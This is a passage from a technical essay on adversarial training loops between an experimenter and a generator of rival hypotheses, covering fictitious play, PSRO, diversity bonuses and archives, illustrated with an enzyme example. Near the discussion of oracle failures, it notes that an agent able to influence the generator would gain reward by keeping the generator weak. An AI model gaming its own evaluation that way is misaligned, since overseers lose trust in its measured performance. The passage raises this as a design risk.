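The rivals' shares are 33%, 22% and 44% after nine rounds, and 30%, 37% and 33% after 100. The *gap*, the total that the two sides could gain by switching, falls from 0.22 after nine rounds to 0.10 after 30 and 0.06 after 100.

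The individual choices don't settle down. The generator proposes C four times in a row in rounds 4 to 7, and by round 96 it has just proposed B fourteen times in a row. Only the tallies approach the equilibrium. The latest experimenter, if deployed after round 9, would always run experiment 3, which A and B both escape. The balanced strategy is to draw an experiment at random from the whole log.

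The log also puts limits on the value of the game. After 100 rounds, the least-used experiment has a 31% share and the most-proposed rival has a 37% share, so the value must lie between 0.31 and 0.37. The lower limit assumes that the generator has considered every possible rival.

Small changes to the rules matter a good deal. If both sides choose at once, the rivals' tally after nine rounds is 1, 3 and 5, which is much less balanced. If the players take turns and ties go to the least-used option, A, B and C rotate, and their shares equal one third after every third round. *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (Robinson, 1951) likewise reports that taking turns seemed to converge faster in numerical examples.

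### Convergence, and how slow it can be

Robinson proved that the gap shrinks to zero in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options, whether or not the players take turns. Her proof uses induction on the size of the table and divides the history into long blocks of equal length. If some option is never a best response during a block, the players are in effect playing a smaller game, which the induction already covers, so the total gap (before dividing by the number of rounds) grows very little. If every option is a best response at some point in the block, no option's tally can be far ahead of another's, so the total gap is at most a fixed multiple of the block's length, however long the game has lasted. In both cases, dividing by the number of rounds brings the gap as close to zero as one likes.

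When a game has several equilibria, the theorem does not guarantee that the frequencies settle on one mixture. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) gives games in which the frequencies keep moving, however the players break ties. A population with two wordings of rival A also has many equilibria, but any division of A's third between the two wordings is equally good, so the experimenter loses nothing if the division drifts.

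The zero-sum condition is more important. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley published a game with three options per player in which fictitious play never converges. One player earns a point for matching the other, the second earns a point for being one step ahead in a cycle, and for some pairs of choices neither earns anything. Each streak of the same pair of choices is eventually about 1.47 times as long as the streak before. Each streak therefore makes up almost a third of the history by the time it ends, so the frequencies keep swinging. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) shows that in rock-paper-scissors, which is zero-sum, each streak is only two rounds longer than the last, so its share of the history shrinks toward zero.

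Designers of a rival generator can make the game non-zero-sum without noticing. A complexity penalty is harmless because it depends only on the generator's own proposal, so one could credit the same amount to the experimenter without changing which experiment is best for it. But if the generator also earns reward for how well the rival it proposes predicts the actual result, its reward is no longer the negative of the experimenter's, and Robinson's theorem does not apply. Krishna and Sjöström (1995), in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play*, prove for a continuous-time version that play in non-zero-sum games cannot, in general, converge cyclically to an equilibrium in which both sides mix more than two options, and the enzyme equilibrium mixes three.

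Convergence could still take too long. Robinson's argument implies that, for a table with m rows and n columns, the gap after t rounds is at most of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)). For the enzyme table, with three experiments and four rivals, this bound is t^(−1/5). In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured a much faster rate, t^(−1/2), for all zero-sum games.

Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, disproved the conjecture for players who may break ties arbitrarily. Their game is the identity matrix, in which each option of one player catches exactly one option of the other. With three options, it is the enzyme game without W. They build a history of play that keeps two options in contention for a long time, lets their tallies drift apart, then levels the tallies and starts again. With n options, the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/n), which is t^(−1/3)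 for the enzyme game without W.

Such a history would not arise by accident, because it needs a different, carefully planned choice at each tie. Daskalakis and Pan found in simulations that random tie-breaking seemed to restore Karlin's rate. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, then proved a rate of t^(−1/2) for the same identity game when both sides choose at once and break ties in a fixed order. Play goes through repeated pairs of phases. Each pair raises the total gap by at most a constant and lasts at least as many rounds as the current total gap. If the total gap rises steadily, then after s pairs it is of order s and the number of rounds, t, is of order s². Dividing the total gap by the number of rounds gives a rate of order 1/√t.

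That left open whether Karlin was right about games without ties. Wang showed that he wasn't, using a game with ten options per player. No ties occur after the first move, and the gap shrinks as t^(−1/3). The game contains three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays in one copy for a long time before moving to the next, and play in each copy undoes some of the progress made in the others.

In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) extended this to every rate t^(−1/k), using (k+1)² − 5 options per player, so 20 options are enough for t^(−1/4). They also checked the construction in Lean, a language for machine-verified proofs. No single exponent therefore covers all zero-sum games, even without ties, and it is still unknown which features of a table guarantee Karlin's rate.

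To reduce the gap to 0.01, ignoring constant factors, the players need the following numbers of rounds.

| Rate | Where it arises | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| t^(−1/2) | Karlin's conjecture; enzyme game with a fixed tie order | 10,000 |
| t^(−1/3) | Enzyme game with adversarial ties; Wang's ten-option game | 1,000,000 |
| t^(−1/4) | Constructed game with twenty options | 100,000,000 |
| t^(−1/5) | Robinson's general guarantee for the enzyme table | 10,000,000,000 |

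The slow games are artificial, and I know of no reason to expect ordinary tables of experiments and rivals to resemble them. But even 10,000 rounds may be too many. A round does not have to involve laboratory work, because both sides can calculate separation from predictions. Making 10,000 calls to a language model is affordable, but retraining the generator 10,000 times probably is not.

Linear programming directly finds the equilibrium for a table as small as the enzyme one, so fictitious play isn't needed there. Fictitious play is useful when nobody can write the table down, because it only requires a way to find a good response to the log.

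### When a learned model supplies the response

In large games such as poker, players cannot compare all strategies to find the best response, and they cannot easily average past strategies. In 2015 Heinrich and colleagues introduced *fictitious self-play*, which uses machine learning for both steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) explains that the agents play against each other, store what happens, and use reinforcement learning on these data to learn an approximate best response to the others' average behaviour. In the neural-network version, according to *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a second model learns by imitation to reproduce the average of everything the agent has played.

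A system that generates rival hypotheses can skip the imitation step. Hypotheses are short, so the system can store every proposal and draw from the log with equal probability. This reproduces the average exactly, whereas a model trained to imitate past proposals might lose the rare ones.

The approximate best response is harder to do without. A 2006 result by Leslie and Collins on "generalised weakened" fictitious play supports it, allowing inexact responses provided that the errors shrink to zero over time. A collapsed generator does not meet this condition. Against a log that contains only experiment 1, its versions of A concede 1 where B would concede 0, and more rounds do not reduce that error.

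### Fifty copies of a weak rival

An experimenter that answers the whole log keeps answering A after the generator has moved on to B, but unfortunately it also keeps answering W. A generator that played an exact best response would not propose W once the log contained an experiment, but an untrained one might well begin with strawmen such as W.

Suppose it proposes W 50 times, and from then on A, B and C equally often. After n serious rivals, W's share of the log is w = 50/(50 + n). The best experiment scores 1/3 + 2w/3, as calculated for the enzyme game, so the exploitability of the log is

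2w/3 = 100/(3(50 + n)).

| Serious rivals since the start | W's share | Best experiment's score | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 450 | 10% | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 950 | 5% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 3,284 | 1.5% | 0.34 | 0.01 |

It takes more than 3,000 good proposals to dilute 50 bad ones to an error of 0.01. This does less harm to an experimenter that computes exact best responses than to one that learns from sampled rivals. With exact best responses, W adds 50 to the tally of every experiment, so their ranking doesn't change. With sampled rivals, when half the log is W, half of the experimenter's training examples give full reward for any experiment, so it learns nothing from them and its average score is misleadingly high.

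The tally of experiments can also become lopsided. While the generator proposes W, all three experiments tie, so under the fixed order the experimenter runs experiment 1 fifty times. The generator then has no reason to propose A until experiments 2 and 3 have each caught up with experiment 1, which takes at least 100 rounds. Choosing at random among tied experiments avoids most of this delay.

Some weak rivals do more damage than W. One is the claim that the rate never levels off, however much substrate one adds. A single run at high substrate refutes it, but experiments 2 and 3 cannot separate it from the focal hypothesis. Fifty copies of this claim give experiment 1 a lead of 50. The generator can then propose B fifty times in a row, and each time the experimenter will answer with experiment 1 and score 0.

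This is consistent with Robinson's theorem, which allows any starting tallies. W's contribution to the error falls as 1/t, faster than Karlin's rate. But a research agent may not have thousands of rounds, so it makes sense to change the weights. The next table shows how many serious rivals are needed under each rule before W contributes at most 0.01, assuming A, B and C have equal weights.

| Rule | Serious rivals needed | What happens to the guarantee |
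|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every round | 3,284 | Robinson's theorem applies |
| Weight proportional to the round number | 362 | Convergence still holds |
| Each entry loses 2% of its weight per round | 186 | Some error remains permanently |
| Delete W | None | Convergence holds if deletions eventually stop |
| Equilibrium weights | One each of A, B and C | Holds only against the rivals in the pool |

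Weighting by round number seems the best compromise among the first three rules. Leslie and Collins's result applies to it because the newest entry's weight shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough for later rounds to outweigh any early history.

With a constant discount, the newest entry always keeps noticeable weight. Even if A, B and C came in perfect rotation, the latest would hold 34.0% of the weight, leaving an exploitability of 0.007 that further rounds cannot remove. A steeper discount reduces the influence of W sooner, but also that of serious rivals. In the extreme case only the latest entry counts, and the original cycling returns. Foster and Young, in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, found that rules with forgetting and a little random noise succeed where fictitious play fails. But their games reward the players for agreeing, so the finding is weak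 evidence about a contest between an experimenter and a generator.

Deleting W is safe because W has no weight at equilibrium, and Robinson's theorem still applies with the edited log as a new starting point. Restarting can also help, and Gass, Zafra and Qiu (1996) found that periodic restarts greatly reduced the number of iterations their version needed. Removing C and barring it from returning would be dangerous, because the experimenter would learn to divide its runs between experiments 1 and 2, neither of which would detect C. Rules for removal therefore need care, and the discussion of archives returns to them.

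Equilibrium weights remove the dependence on history. The system keeps one copy of each rival, works out every rival's result against every experiment, and solves the game those results define. W immediately gets a weight of zero. This method requires a full table of results, with a new column for each new rival. Response oracles build on this calculation.

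## Response oracles, or growing a pool one best response at a time

Nobody can write down a table that covers every rival hypothesis, so the *double oracle* method starts with a small table, solves it, and enlarges it only where one of the players could do better. McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced the method in 2003 for planning against an adversary who controls the costs. Each player has an *oracle*, which is any procedure that finds a best response, and each player's pool of options grows by one best response at a time.

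### The loop and its meta-solver

The *meta-game* is the table for the current pools, treated as a game. The method works as follows for experiments and rivals.

```
start with a small pool of experiments X and a small pool of rivals R
repeat:
    fill in the separation of every experiment in X from every rival in R
    solve this meta-game for a mixture p over X and a mixture q over R
    x = the experiment, from all possible ones, that scores highest against q
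    r = the rival, from all admissible ones, that scores lowest against p
    if neither x nor r improves on the value of the meta-game: stop
    add x to X if it improves, and add r to R if it improves
return p and q
```

If the full lists are finite and the oracles are exact, the loop must end, because every round before the last adds a new option to at least one pool. When it ends, neither player has a better reply on the full lists. The two mixtures are therefore an equilibrium of the whole game, even if most options never entered the table.

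Lanctot and colleagues generalised this method in 2017 as *policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO. The options are now whole policies, which are trained strategies for playing a game such as poker, and reinforcement learning finds an approximate best response. The user can also choose the *meta-solver*, the rule that turns the table into mixtures. Computing an equilibrium gives the double oracle method, while putting equal weights on all past responses gives fictitious play.

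Lanctot and colleagues noted that a response trained only against the equilibrium mixture may do badly in situations that this mixture never produces. Their meta-solvers therefore give every pool member a minimum weight. One of them, projected replicator dynamics, raises a member's weight when it scores above the current average, lowers it otherwise, and then lifts any weight that has fallen below the minimum. In the enzyme game, a minimum of 3% would keep W, the claim that the enzyme does nothing, at 3% of the mixture. By the earlier formula, this would raise exploitability by a modest 0.02.

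With approximate oracles, the stopping condition needs a margin, because a tiny measured gain may be noise. *PolicyEvolve* (2025) uses a language model to write game-playing programs, and adds a new program to the global pool only after revising it until it wins more than 60% of the time. Other projects fix the number of rounds in advance.

### The enzyme game, starting from a strawman

Suppose that the pools start with experiment 1 and rival W, and that both oracles are exact and break ties alphabetically. The last column of the table is explained below it.

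| Experiments | Rivals | Value | Equilibrium of the meta-game | Improving response | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | 1 | 1 against W | B, gains 1 | 1 |
| 1 | W, B | 0 | 1 against B | Experiment 2, gains 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | W, B | 1 | 2 against W or B | A, gains 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | W, B, A | 1/2 | 1 and 2 equally, against A and B equally | C, gains 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 2 | W, B, A, C | 0 | 1 or 2, against C | Experiment 3, gains 1 | 1/3 |
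| 1, 2, 3 | W, B, A, C | 1/3 | A third each on 1, 2, 3 and on A, B, C | None | 0 |

W stays in the pool to the end with a weight of zero, so nobody has to delete it.

The value jumps between 0 and 1 because it mostly reflects which side moved last. The gain from the best deviation is a poor guide to progress as well. It rises from 1/2 to 1 after C enters, although C was the missing serious rival. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, propose a steadier measure, *population exploitability*, which is the exploitability of the best mixtures the pools could form, whether or not the meta-solver chose them. It can never rise as the pools grow. (The table shows the total for both players, which Yao and colleagues halve.)

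In this run the method saved no work, because all three experiments and all four rivals ended up in the table. Lanctot and colleagues warn that in the worst case the method enumerates every option, as in rock-paper-scissors. It saves work when most options are redundant. If the generator could also propose ninety rewordings of A and fifty more strawmen like W, the run would still end after the same five additions.

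### Why copies do no harm to the weights

If A′ is an exact copy of A, their terms in the expected score of experiment x combine into (q(A) + q(A′))·s(x, A), where q gives the weights and s the separation. Only their total weight matters, so the meta-solver gives the pair the same third that A would get alone. With equal weights, each copy would increase A's total share, as the earlier example with ten copies showed.

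In 2018, Balduzzi and colleagues used this property to rate game-playing agents, in a method they called *Nash averaging*. Adding near-identical opponents or tasks to the test set can change an agent's ordinary average score, but not its score against the equilibrium mixture. The equilibrium may not be unique, so they choose the one that spreads its weight most evenly.

An exact oracle would never add a copy of a pool member anyway, because no member improves on the value at equilibrium.

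Near-copies are different because they can bring a small gain. With graded separation, the generator can make rival A harder to detect by weakening its inhibition. In the earlier numerical example, doubling Kᵢ from 1000 to 2000 lowers the separation at the highest dose from 25 to about 17, and doubling Kᵢ again lowers the separation to 10. An exact oracle would immediately propose the weakest inhibition that the admission test allows. A learned oracle may approach that limit gradually, adding another version of A each round without proposing B or C.

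The same happens in games. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) attributes the poor results of standard PSRO in several games to a cyclic phase, in which the oracle keeps finding strategies already in the pool. These copies take up oracle calls that could have found new strategies.

### Rewarding an oracle for being different

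Several groups have therefore added a diversity term to the oracle's objective, or changed which opponents it trains against. *Rectified Nash*, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2019, was designed for symmetric games, where both players choose from the same options. Its measure of diversity is

qᵀ⌊M⌋₊q,

where M is the table of results, q is the equilibrium mixture, and ⌊ ⌋₊ replaces negative entries with zero. It counts how the members with positive weight beat one another and ignores how they lose. In training, each of these members produces a successor by playing only against the members it beats or ties with.

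Ignoring weaknesses can stop the search too early. Perez Nieves and colleagues repeat an example by McAleer and colleagues in which rock-paper-scissors gains a fourth option, X, that scores 2/5 against each of the others. Rock's successor trains only against rock and scissors. Rock averages 1/2 against that pair and X only 2/5, so rock remains the best response. Paper and scissors are likewise their own best responses, so X is never added and the pool stays exploitable by 2/5. Ordinary PSRO would find X at once, because X scores 2/5 against the full mixture while every member of the pool averages 0.

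Perez Nieves and colleagues instead use determinants. Take M to have one row per pool member, holding its results against each opponent, and let L = MMᵀ. Their measure is

Tr(I − (L + I)⁻¹) = Σ λᵢ/(1 + λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of L. It equals the expected size of a random subset drawn so that members with similar results rarely appear together. The oracle then maximises its score against the opponent's mixture plus a constant τ times this measure.

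According to Yao and colleagues, a 2021 method by Liu and colleagues combines two terms. *Response diversity* is the distance between the newcomer's results m and the closest results that any mixture of existing members could produce:

min over β of ‖Mᵀβ − m‖, where β is a set of probabilities.

*Behavioural diversity* compares how often the newcomer and the current mixture take each action in each situation. It can therefore distinguish two strategies that get the same results.

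The next table includes all three experiments and applies the determinantal and response terms to an enzyme pool that already contains A and B.

| Rival added | Rise in determinantal measure | Response distance | Exploitability of the best mixture afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of A | 0.17 | 0 | 1/6 |
| C | 0.50 | 1.22 | 0 |
| W | 0.50 | 1.22 | 1/6 |

Both terms count against the copy, but neither distinguishes C from W. Only the best-response part of the objective favors C, because C escapes experiments 1 and 2, which both catch W. If the oracle doesn't produce C and τ is large (above 1.5 here), it will choose W over another copy of A.

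Most of the earlier diversity terms aim to enlarge a pool's *gamescape*, the set of all results that mixtures of the pool can achieve against the opponents in the table. Yao and colleagues raise a more general objection by proving that enlarging the gamescape is neither sufficient nor necessary for lowering population exploitability. They also suspect that it can encourage a player to lose on purpose to get unusual results.

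The enzyme game shows how this happens. Suppose the only experiment found so far is experiment 1, and the only rival is B, which scores 0. Adding W extends the range of achievable scores from just 0 to the whole interval from 0 to 1, but the exploitability of the rivals' best mixture stays at 2/3. Adding C leaves the gamescape unchanged, since C also scores 0 against experiment 1, yet exploitability falls to 1/6. A measure based on results therefore gives credit for adding W, the strawman, but none for adding C, the serious rival, because the experiment that would show how C differs isn't in the table yet.

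Their alternative, *policy-space diversity*, compares the strategies themselves. The oracle looks for the policy π that maximises

u(π, σ) + λ · min over π′ in H of dist(π, π′).

Here u is the score against the opponent's mixture σ, H is the set of all mixtures of existing members, and λ sets the weight of the diversity term. The distance is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actions two policies would take in the same situation. For hypotheses, the natural equivalent is the divergence between predicted outcomes over all listed experiments, including experiments not yet in the pool.

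Enlarging H can never raise population exploitability, which is an advantage over the gamescape, but it may lower exploitability only slightly or not at all. W also enlarges H and would get a larger bonus than C, as with the earlier distance measures, so the admission test is still necessary.

In eight-card Goofspiel, Yao and colleagues' agent won 57.8% of its matches against ordinary PSRO and 64.2% against rectified Nash. Ordinary PSRO won 61.3% of its matches against rectified Nash, so a badly chosen diversity rule can be worse than none. The best λ varied between games, and Yao and colleagues offer no rule for choosing it. Perez Nieves and colleagues report exploitability near zero in almost all of 28 games with their determinantal term. For one game, built from 888 agents trained on StarCraft, they needed fewer than 50 of those agents.

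### Solvers against problem instances

*Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies PSRO to programs written by a language model. The programs on one side are heuristics, quick rules for finding good solutions to problems too large to solve exactly. Earlier systems had a model write a heuristic, scored it on a fixed set of problem instances, and asked the model to improve it. Ke and colleagues argue that such heuristics overfit to the fixed set, which stops exposing weaknesses once the heuristic does well on it.

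Their method, Algorithm Space Response Oracles or ASRO, adds a second pool of programs that generate instances. The payoff for solver s and generator g is the average of

(V(s, x) − v\*(x)) / v\*(x)

over instances x produced by g, where V is the cost of the solver's answer and v\* is a reference cost from a strong conventional solver or a lower bound. Solvers try to make this gap small and generators try to make it large.

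Each of the eight rounds fills in the table, solves it for an equilibrium, and calls an oracle for each side. The oracle is a short evolutionary search with DeepSeek-V3.2. It keeps 10 or 20 programs, each with a written description of its idea, and produces variants with five kinds of prompt. Some are for generating ideas unlike the parents', and others are for refining, retuning or simplifying a parent. After two to four generations, the best program joins the pool. Between 30% and 40% of the solvers' training instances always come from a simple base generator, which stops the solvers from specialising too early in strange instances.

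The main baseline is Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), which uses the same search but trains only on the base generator's instances. Ke and colleagues tested both methods on packing items into bins as they arrive, finding the shortest tour through a set of cities, and routing delivery vehicles of limited capacity. The first table gives the percentage gap for some of the packing and routing tests.

| Test set | EoH | ASRO |
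|---|---|---|
| Packing: the baseline's training distribution | 1.56 | 1.20 |
| Packing: Falkenauer T | 12.11 | 7.11 |
| Packing: Hard28, random order | 8.40 | 8.06 |
| Packing: Hard28, smallest items first | 40.02 | 12.45 |
| Routing: family B | 12.22 | 10.49 |
| Routing: family F | 59.78 | 28.71 |
| Routing: family X | 25.71 | 13.65 |

ASRO also beat the baseline on every other test set, including the distribution the baseline was trained on. The gains were generally larger on irregular problems. In one bin-packing run, the equilibrium put most of its weight on a generator whose sequences look easy at first but leave awkward gaps in the bins. The next solver avoided those gaps by using slightly looser fits.

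The tour problem is the most informative because Ke and colleagues tested the method on it with parts removed. This table shows the gap in percent by number of cities. The last column is for random cities like those the baseline was trained on.

| Training | Up to 200 | 201–500 | 501–1000 | Over 1000 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EoH, fixed instances | 0.77 | 1.99 | 3.40 | 4.20 | 0.27 |
| EoH, five kinds of instance | 0.44 | 1.17 | 2.03 | 3.66 | 0.28 |
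| Each side answers only the latest opponent | 0.30 | 1.06 | 2.22 | 3.50 | 0.22 |
| ASRO, comparison run | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.73 | 2.82 | 0.06 |
| ASRO, main experiment | 0.21 | 0.49 | 1.43 | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| ASRO, same running time as EoH | 0.32 | 0.94 | 2.42 | 3.99 | 0.12 |

The third row is the most relevant comparison for deciding whether to keep a population. The method there has an adversary but no memory, and it achieves about 70% of ASRO's improvement on tours of 201 to 1000 cities and about half on the largest tours. The pools and equilibrium weights supply the rest. Their contribution is useful but smaller than the headline comparison with EoH suggests, and the table has no error bars.

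The result does not depend on one model. A much smaller model, LLaMA-3-8B, beat the DeepSeek baseline on all but the largest tours when it ran inside ASRO. With ReEvo, a different evolutionary search, the gains on the benchmark tours were smaller, for example a drop from 1.35 to 1.19 on tours of 201 to 500 cities.

Ke and colleagues also track exploitability, which generally fell over the rounds, with some temporary increases in bin packing. But they estimate it with the same kind of approximate best response that builds the pools, so if the generator fails to find a harder instance, the estimate will be low even if one exists.

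### When the players are experiments and hypotheses

In Ke and colleagues' game, any valid instance is a fair test, since a good solver should handle them all. But a hypothesis that is hard to separate from the focal one may just be gerrymandered, like the saturating curve with an exception at concentration 37. The generator's oracle therefore has to search only among rivals that pass the admission test. It will exploit any loopholes in that test, because the best responses are the gerrymandered rivals that the test fails to exclude.

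The table is also easier to fill in for hypotheses than for games, because its entries come from predictions. But each new experiment adds a row, and every old rival then needs a prediction for it. If a language model writes those predictions afterwards, it can tailor them to the new experiment. A rival written as a program that calculates its predictions avoids this problem, if the program covers the new kind of experiment.

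Real data also change the game because one clean experiment can refute a rival for good, whereas rock remains a legal move however often it has lost. Once the lab has run experiment 1 and seen no fall in rate, A should lose its weight, whatever weight the equilibrium gave it, and the system must solve the game again.

The biggest difficulty is that the generator's oracle may miss the strongest rival. Suppose it never proposes C, inhibition by the product. The enzyme run then stops at the fourth row of its table, with experiments 1 and 2, rivals W, A and B, and a value of 1/2. The experimenter gains nothing by adding experiment 3, which separates neither A nor B. Neither oracle finds an improvement, so measured exploitability is zero, and the agent gets 1/2 instead of 1/3 without ever testing for product inhibition.

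A failure of the experimenter's oracle would be easier to spot. If it missed experiment 3, C would escape every time and the agent's reward would drop to 0, which gives everyone a reason to look for a better experiment. But a missing rival raises the agent's reward, so an agent with any influence over the generator would benefit from keeping the generator weak.

In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) show how much the oracle's quality can matter. They ran PSRO for 20 rounds with Gemini 2.5 Pro writing each new strategy as a program, and compared several ways of using the model. The game was Leduc hold'em, a small six-card form of poker, in matches of 100 hands. They estimated exploitability as the worst average loss to any of three test opponents: a near-optimal player, one that always calls and one that folds whenever it can.

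| Oracle | Estimated exploitability |
|---|---|
| Evolutionary search over programs (AlphaEvolve) | 4.4 |
| One program, revised up to ten times if it loses | 9.8 |
| One program, no revision | 19.6 |
| Neural network trained by reinforcement learning | 58.4 |

The loop was the same in every case, but the measured exploitability of the final mixtures differed by more than a factor of ten. True exploitability could be higher, because a specially trained opponent might do better than these three. The result in the last row probably reflects that particular network and its training more than reinforcement learning in general.

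The oracle also needs information about its opponents. In matches of 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors, a single-attempt oracle that received descriptions of the opposing programs produced a mixture that lost at most 67 points to any of 43 test programs. Without those descriptions, the mixture lost up to 614. A rival generator should therefore receive the current mixture of experiments, and preferably some experiments with little or no weight. Hennes and colleagues found that showing the oracle the top five opponents generally worked better than showing only those above a minimum weight. They suggest that the equilibrium often concentrates on the newest program, so a minimum weight would leave the oracle with only one opponent.

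For hypotheses, there's no near-optimal opponent to use as a test, but a designer can hide a known rival and see whether the generator finds it. In the enzyme example, one could remove product inhibition from the generator's source material, run the loop, and check whether C appears before the loop stops. A language model may remember C from its training data, so recently discovered or invented mechanisms make a better test. If the generator misses many of the hidden rivals, its failure to find more improvements is weak evidence that none remain.

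## Archives of past rivals, and what to keep

The pools in the response-oracle method only grow. This is manageable in the enzyme game, which ends with four rivals, but in a long project every new experiment requires a prediction from every rival in the pool. An *archive* is a store of rivals that lasts across rounds, and three rules define it. An entry rule determines which proposals get in, a removal rule determines which members leave, and a sampling rule determines which members the experimenter faces and how often.

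Most of the designs come from research on *coevolution*, where two sides of a contest evolve against each other. The designers wanted to prevent forgetting, which Ficici and Pollack's *A Game-Theoretic Memory Mechanism for Coevolution* (2003) describes as the loss of a trait that the search needs again later. In the enzyme game, an experimenter forgets in this sense if it gives up experiment 1 as soon as the generator moves on from A.

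### The hall of fame

Rosin and Belew introduced the *hall of fame* in 1997. The best candidate of each generation is added, none are removed, and new opponents play against a random sample of the members. Applied to rival hypotheses, this is the log from fictitious play, except that the experimenter faces a few entries instead of the average of them all. If A, B and C each make up a third of the archive, a sample of five misses C 13% of the time. If early copies of W fill half the archive and the other three share the rest equally, the sample misses C 40% of the time.

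Many versions keep only the champions of the last few generations. This removes old copies of W, but it can also lose serious rivals. In the earlier run of fictitious play, the generator at one point proposed B fourteen times in a row, so an archive of the last ten champions would then have contained only B.

De Jong, in *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive* (2004), objects that such archives select tests for their own success as players, when they should select them for how much they reveal about the other side. These archives also don't guarantee progress. A stricter method of Rosin's does, and it requires each side in turn to find an option that beats everything the other side has stored. But the method assumes that such an option exists, and in the enzyme game it soon doesn't. Experiment 1 beats A, and B escapes experiment 1, but no experiment separates both A and B from the focal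 hypothesis, so the search stalls before C enters.

### The Nash memory

Ficici and Pollack's *Nash memory* avoids the stall by looking for a mixture instead of a single winner. Its set N holds the rivals with positive weight in the current equilibrium, and its set M holds earlier finds that currently have no weight. A proposal enters if it beats the current mixture. The system then solves the game over N, M and the newcomers together, puts every rival with positive weight into N, and moves the others to M.

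The response-oracle run on the enzyme game shows what M is for. In the fifth row of its table, the pool contains only experiments 1 and 2. C escapes both, so it has all the weight, and W, A and B are left in M. When experiment 3 arrives, A and B must each have a third of the weight again. If M has room for only two rivals and the system drops one at random, it loses A or B two times out of three. Dropping the rival that has spent the fewest rounds at equilibrium is no safer, because A has been there only once and W at least once.

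De Jong notes that the Nash memory is guaranteed never to get worse only if M can grow without limit. Manning (2010) points out in *Using Resource-Limited Nash Memory to Improve an Othello Evaluation Function* that this might be an obstacle in a game as large as Othello. The original version also handles only symmetric games. Experiments and hypotheses play different roles, so they need the extension in *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games* (Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis, 2006), which has an N and an M for each side.

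Both versions contributed to policy-space response oracles, according to Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*. There is some evidence that they also reduce collapse. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* applies the parallel version to pairs of neural networks, in which one generates fake data and the other is trained to spot it, and reports less collapse in the generator's output than with ordinary training.

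### Keeping the rivals that tell experiments apart

Equilibrium weights depend on how hard a rival is to separate from the focal hypothesis. De Jong and Pollack, in *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function* (2003), judge a test by what it reveals about the candidates that take it. A test makes a *distinction* between two candidates if one of them scores higher on it than the other. In the enzyme game the rivals are the tests and the experiments are the candidates, so rival r makes the distinction "x over y" if

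s(x, r) > s(y, r),

where s is separation. Three experiments allow six distinctions.

| Rival | Separated by | Distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| A: substrate inhibits | Experiment 1 | 1 over 2, 1 over 3 |
| B: cooperative binding | Experiment 2 | 2 over 1, 2 over 3 |
| C: product inhibits | Experiment 3 | 3 over 1, 3 over 2 |
| W: enzyme does nothing | All three | None |

A, B and C stay, because each makes two distinctions that no other rival makes. W goes, because every experiment scores the same against it. (When a whole set of tests is like this, coevolution researchers speak of disengagement.)

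De Jong and Pollack call a set of tests *complete* if it makes every distinction that any possible test could make among the current candidates. They prove that a complete set is enough to compare the candidates on every quality that matters to their performance, provided the tests reflect those qualities faithfully. A complete set for n candidates never needs more than n² tests. If the candidates are experiments and the tests are rival hypotheses, a lab with 30 experiments would need at most 900 rivals, even if the generator had proposed a hundred thousand.

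A program applying the distinction rule has to remove rivals one at a time. If the archive contains A and an exact copy of A, neither makes a distinction of its own, so a program that checks both before removing either will delete both. A version of A with weaker inhibition makes the same two distinctions as A but is harder to separate, so among rivals that make the same distinctions, the archive should keep the one that is hardest to separate. The claim that the rate never levels off also has the same column as A. If that claim were admitted first, A would look redundant, even though old data may already refute the claim. The admission test therefore has to come before the distinction rule.

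The rule's result also depends on which experiments the pool contains. If it contains only experiments 1 and 2, C escapes both and so does not distinguish between them. C then looks as useless as W, even though it is the generator's best response.

Tests can sometimes be compressed further by placing them on shared axes. Two tests belong on the same axis if one is a stronger version of the other. *The challenge of accurate evaluation* gives an example from Nim, a game of removing matches from rows. With rows of one and three matches, the second player has nine strategies that lead to different results, and two axes are enough to describe them all. Versions of A with weaker and weaker inhibition share an axis, because any dose that exposes a weak version also exposes a strong one, but A, B and C still need an axis each.

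### Pareto archives

De Jong's Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive (IPCA) can admit C by considering new rivals and new experiments together. One experiment *dominates* another if it separates every stored rival at least as well and at least one better. The archive keeps only experiments that no other dominates.

Suppose the archive contains experiments 1 and 2 and rivals A and B. Experiment 3 separates neither A nor B, so it would not get in on its own. Nor would a third rival, C, because only experiment 3 separates it. If experiment 3 and C arrive in the same round, both get in. If they arrive in different rounds, neither does, and the generator has to propose C again in a round when experiment 3 also arrives. De Jong's convergence result therefore assumes a finite number of candidates and tests, each of which always has some chance of appearing.

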